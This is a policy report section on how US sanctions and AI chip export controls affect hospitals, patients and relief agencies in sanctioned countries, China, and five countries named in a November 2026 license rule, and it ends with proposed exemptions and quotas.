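The United States has lifted most of its sanctions on Syria since the fall of Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. President Trump ended the main sanctions program in June 2025, and in September BIS began letting exporters send goods that are not on the control list without a license. In December 2025 Congress repealed the Caesar Act, which threatened sanctions on foreign companies that did business with Syria. These changes help Syrian hospitals buy ordinary medical supplies, but the September license exemption does not cover advanced chips, because they are on the control list.

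The documented harm in these countries comes mostly from sanctions on trade and payments, not from chip rules. In Iran, dressings and other medicines were missing because banks or suppliers wouldn't handle them. In Cuba, two ventilator suppliers stopped selling to the health service in 2020 after an American company bought them. The Cuban case resembles the headquarters test for chips because a change in ownership affected what patients could get.

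Chip controls could add to this harm if medicine comes to depend on large AI models, but that is a prediction. Iranian and Cuban hospitals also have older problems, including weak currencies, poor economic management and, in Cuba, long power cuts. Sanctions make some of these problems worse, but American policy does not account for every missing scanner or server.

These hospitals can't rely on renting chips instead. The remote access rule doesn't require a license for small amounts of computing, so it wouldn't stop a data center in Norway from renting eight H200s to a hospital in Tehran. But Treasury sanctions generally prevent American companies from offering the service, and foreign companies may fear losing access to American banks. OpenAI and Anthropic have also long left Iran and Cuba off their lists of supported countries.

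### Patients and public services in China

Chinese hospitals have adopted large AI models despite the controls. More than 300 had begun using DeepSeek's models by early 2025, according to a commentary in the medical journal *JAMA*. The full version of DeepSeek's R1 model has 671 billion weights. At one byte each, these fit in the 768 gigabytes of combined memory on eight H20 chips, which Nvidia could still sell to China without a license at the time. Smaller versions run on one or two cards.

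In the commentary, physicians worried that hospitals were adopting the models too fast, because the models can give convincing but wrong answers. A control that delays a hospital's use of AI may therefore spare some patients harm while denying others a benefit. Assessing the health effects would require measuring diagnoses and treatment, not just counting a hospital's chips.

The controls are more likely to affect hospitals by raising the price of chips. Some Chinese public institutions buy restricted chips at well above the earlier price, as the university purchases show, and a hospital that does the same has less to spend on nurses or drugs. The controls may not explain the whole increase, because chips are scarce everywhere in 2026. Beijing has also discouraged or blocked purchases of chips that Washington was willing to sell. When Douhan visited China in 2024, her published concerns were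 mainly about jobs and markets lost because of sanctions, not hospital computing.

A chip shortage would probably matter most for training new medical models, because training a model on millions of scans takes more chips than using a downloaded one. The controls may slow this work in China, and patients elsewhere could also lose out if the Chinese developers would have published their models. The size of that loss is unknown.

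### Quotas and the five countries named in 2026

The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 dealt more directly with hospitals than any other chip rule. It would have exempted small orders from the national limit on chips. *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a White House fact sheet published with the rule, says this exception covered the overwhelming majority of chip orders and lists universities, medical institutions and research organizations as typical buyers.

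The White House said the national limit would leave enough chips for foreign governments, health care providers and local businesses. But the limit reserved no chips for health care, so a local cloud company serving a hospital could have been unable to get them if other companies had used up the quota first. A country could have doubled its limit by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls, energy and security. The rule's effects were only predicted, because BIS abandoned it before companies had to comply.

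The license requirement of November 2026 is in force. It names five countries, none of them low-income, with about 600 million people in total, nearly half of them in Indonesia. Brazil's public health system alone serves most of the country's more than 200 million people.

Early reactions were mostly about business. Singapore defended its reputation as a trusted hub and asked American officials about the details (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). In Malaysia, The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported calls for clearer guidance and more support for companies. CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) focused on the region's data center industry.

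The effects documented so far are commercial, such as halted server shipments and delayed loans. It is too early to see an effect on patients. BIS normally has 90 days to decide on a license application or refer it to the president, according to GAO, so a hospital that applied on the first day might not hear until 17 February 2027.

Hospitals in the five countries can still rent chips from American cloud companies, which have data centers in several of those countries and are largely exempt from the new license requirement. This limits the harm but increases dependence on foreign suppliers. Renting can also cost more than buying. At $3 per chip-hour, renting eight chips around the clock costs about $210,000 a year, nearly as much as buying them.

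Most low-income countries face no license requirement for these chips, and lack of money and electricity is a much greater obstacle. The World Health Organization (WHO) and its partners estimated in 2023 that nearly a billion people in poorer countries depended on health facilities with unreliable electricity or none. Woodward and Rogoyski write that two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power used for frontier AI. Removing every export control would do little to improve access to computing for clinics without reliable electricity.

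### How much computing hospitals and relief agencies need

Many useful medical and relief tools need very little computing. In 2021 the WHO recommended software that reads chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis, and some of it runs on a laptop without an internet connection. Google DeepMind trained its GraphCast weather model in about four weeks on 32 of Google's own chips, which together have the arithmetic speed of about nine H100s. The trained model can produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one of those Google chips, and a relief agency could use the forecast to prepare for a storm.

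These examples support the view that smaller models or rented chips can meet most humanitarian needs. A hospital can run a model with a few billion parameters on an ordinary graphics card that falls below the control thresholds. It can rent more computing power for unusual tasks, and the limit in the remote access rule is equivalent to about 758 H100s.

The argument is weaker for the best general models, which may give better advice on difficult cases or in languages that small models handle badly. These models need a large server or a reliable internet connection. The International Telecommunication Union estimates that only about a quarter of people in low-income countries used the internet in 2024, and connections are least reliable during floods and wars, when aid workers need them most. Some countries also restrict sending patient records abroad.

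### Harms that the controls may prevent

Patients also suffer from the kinds of attack the controls are meant to prevent. Even without AI, a computer virus called WannaCry disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts in 2017 and led to an estimated 19,000 canceled appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for the attack. An engineered disease could be far deadlier, and poorer countries would have the fewest hospital beds for patients.

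A small reduction in the risk of a mass-casualty attack could outweigh a lot of inconvenience. As a hypothetical example, if the controls lowered the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people by one in 100,000, they would save ten lives a year on average. Nobody has measured the actual reduction, or how many lives the blocked chips might have saved.

Controls on chips are unlikely to prevent most attacks on hospitals. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found the best public models in early 2026 could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company, for about £65 per attempt. An attacker who spends so little doesn't need a large cluster of chips. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the AI attacks seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched software, so a hospital can protect itself fairly well by fixing these.

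### Proposed remedies

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could exempt medical and relief work, as it exempted recommender systems, but it would be difficult to check what a buyer does with the chips. BIS has conceded that focused controls can be more complex than controls on a whole country. An exemption would be easiest to enforce for sealed medical devices and for hospitals that already accept inspections, and hardest for a cloud company that says its customers are hospitals.

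BIS could allow small quotas of chips for health care by reviving the Diffusion Rule's exception with a much lower limit. The exception was for amounts of computing that "do not present significant national security risks", according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. With a limit of 16 chips per hospital, smugglers would need 1,000 hospitals, instead of ten front companies, to assemble the 16,000 chips for the training run described at the beginning. The limit would meet most hospitals' needs without officials having to judge each project, though BIS would still have to confirm that the hospitals exist.

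Hosted access would let a hospital or aid group use a model or chips in another country, and the owner could cut off anyone who misused them. But a government can cut off honest users just as quickly, as the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models showed. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries seek guarantees of access, keep open-weight models as a fallback, run models on infrastructure they control, and share computing with their neighbors. For nearly all countries, training their own frontier models would be unrealistic, because the cost of the leading models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year.

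The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) promised in 2023 to review its controls regularly and change them where necessary. Companies had asked for published statistics on pending, refused and returned applications. If BIS listed health and aid organizations separately in these statistics, researchers could see how many waited and for how long without learning any company's secrets. Health ministries in the five countries could record prices, delivery times and canceled projects now, before the new requirement has had much effect. They and aid groups can also send BIS evidence during the comment period, which Morrison Foerster says ends on 19 January 2027.
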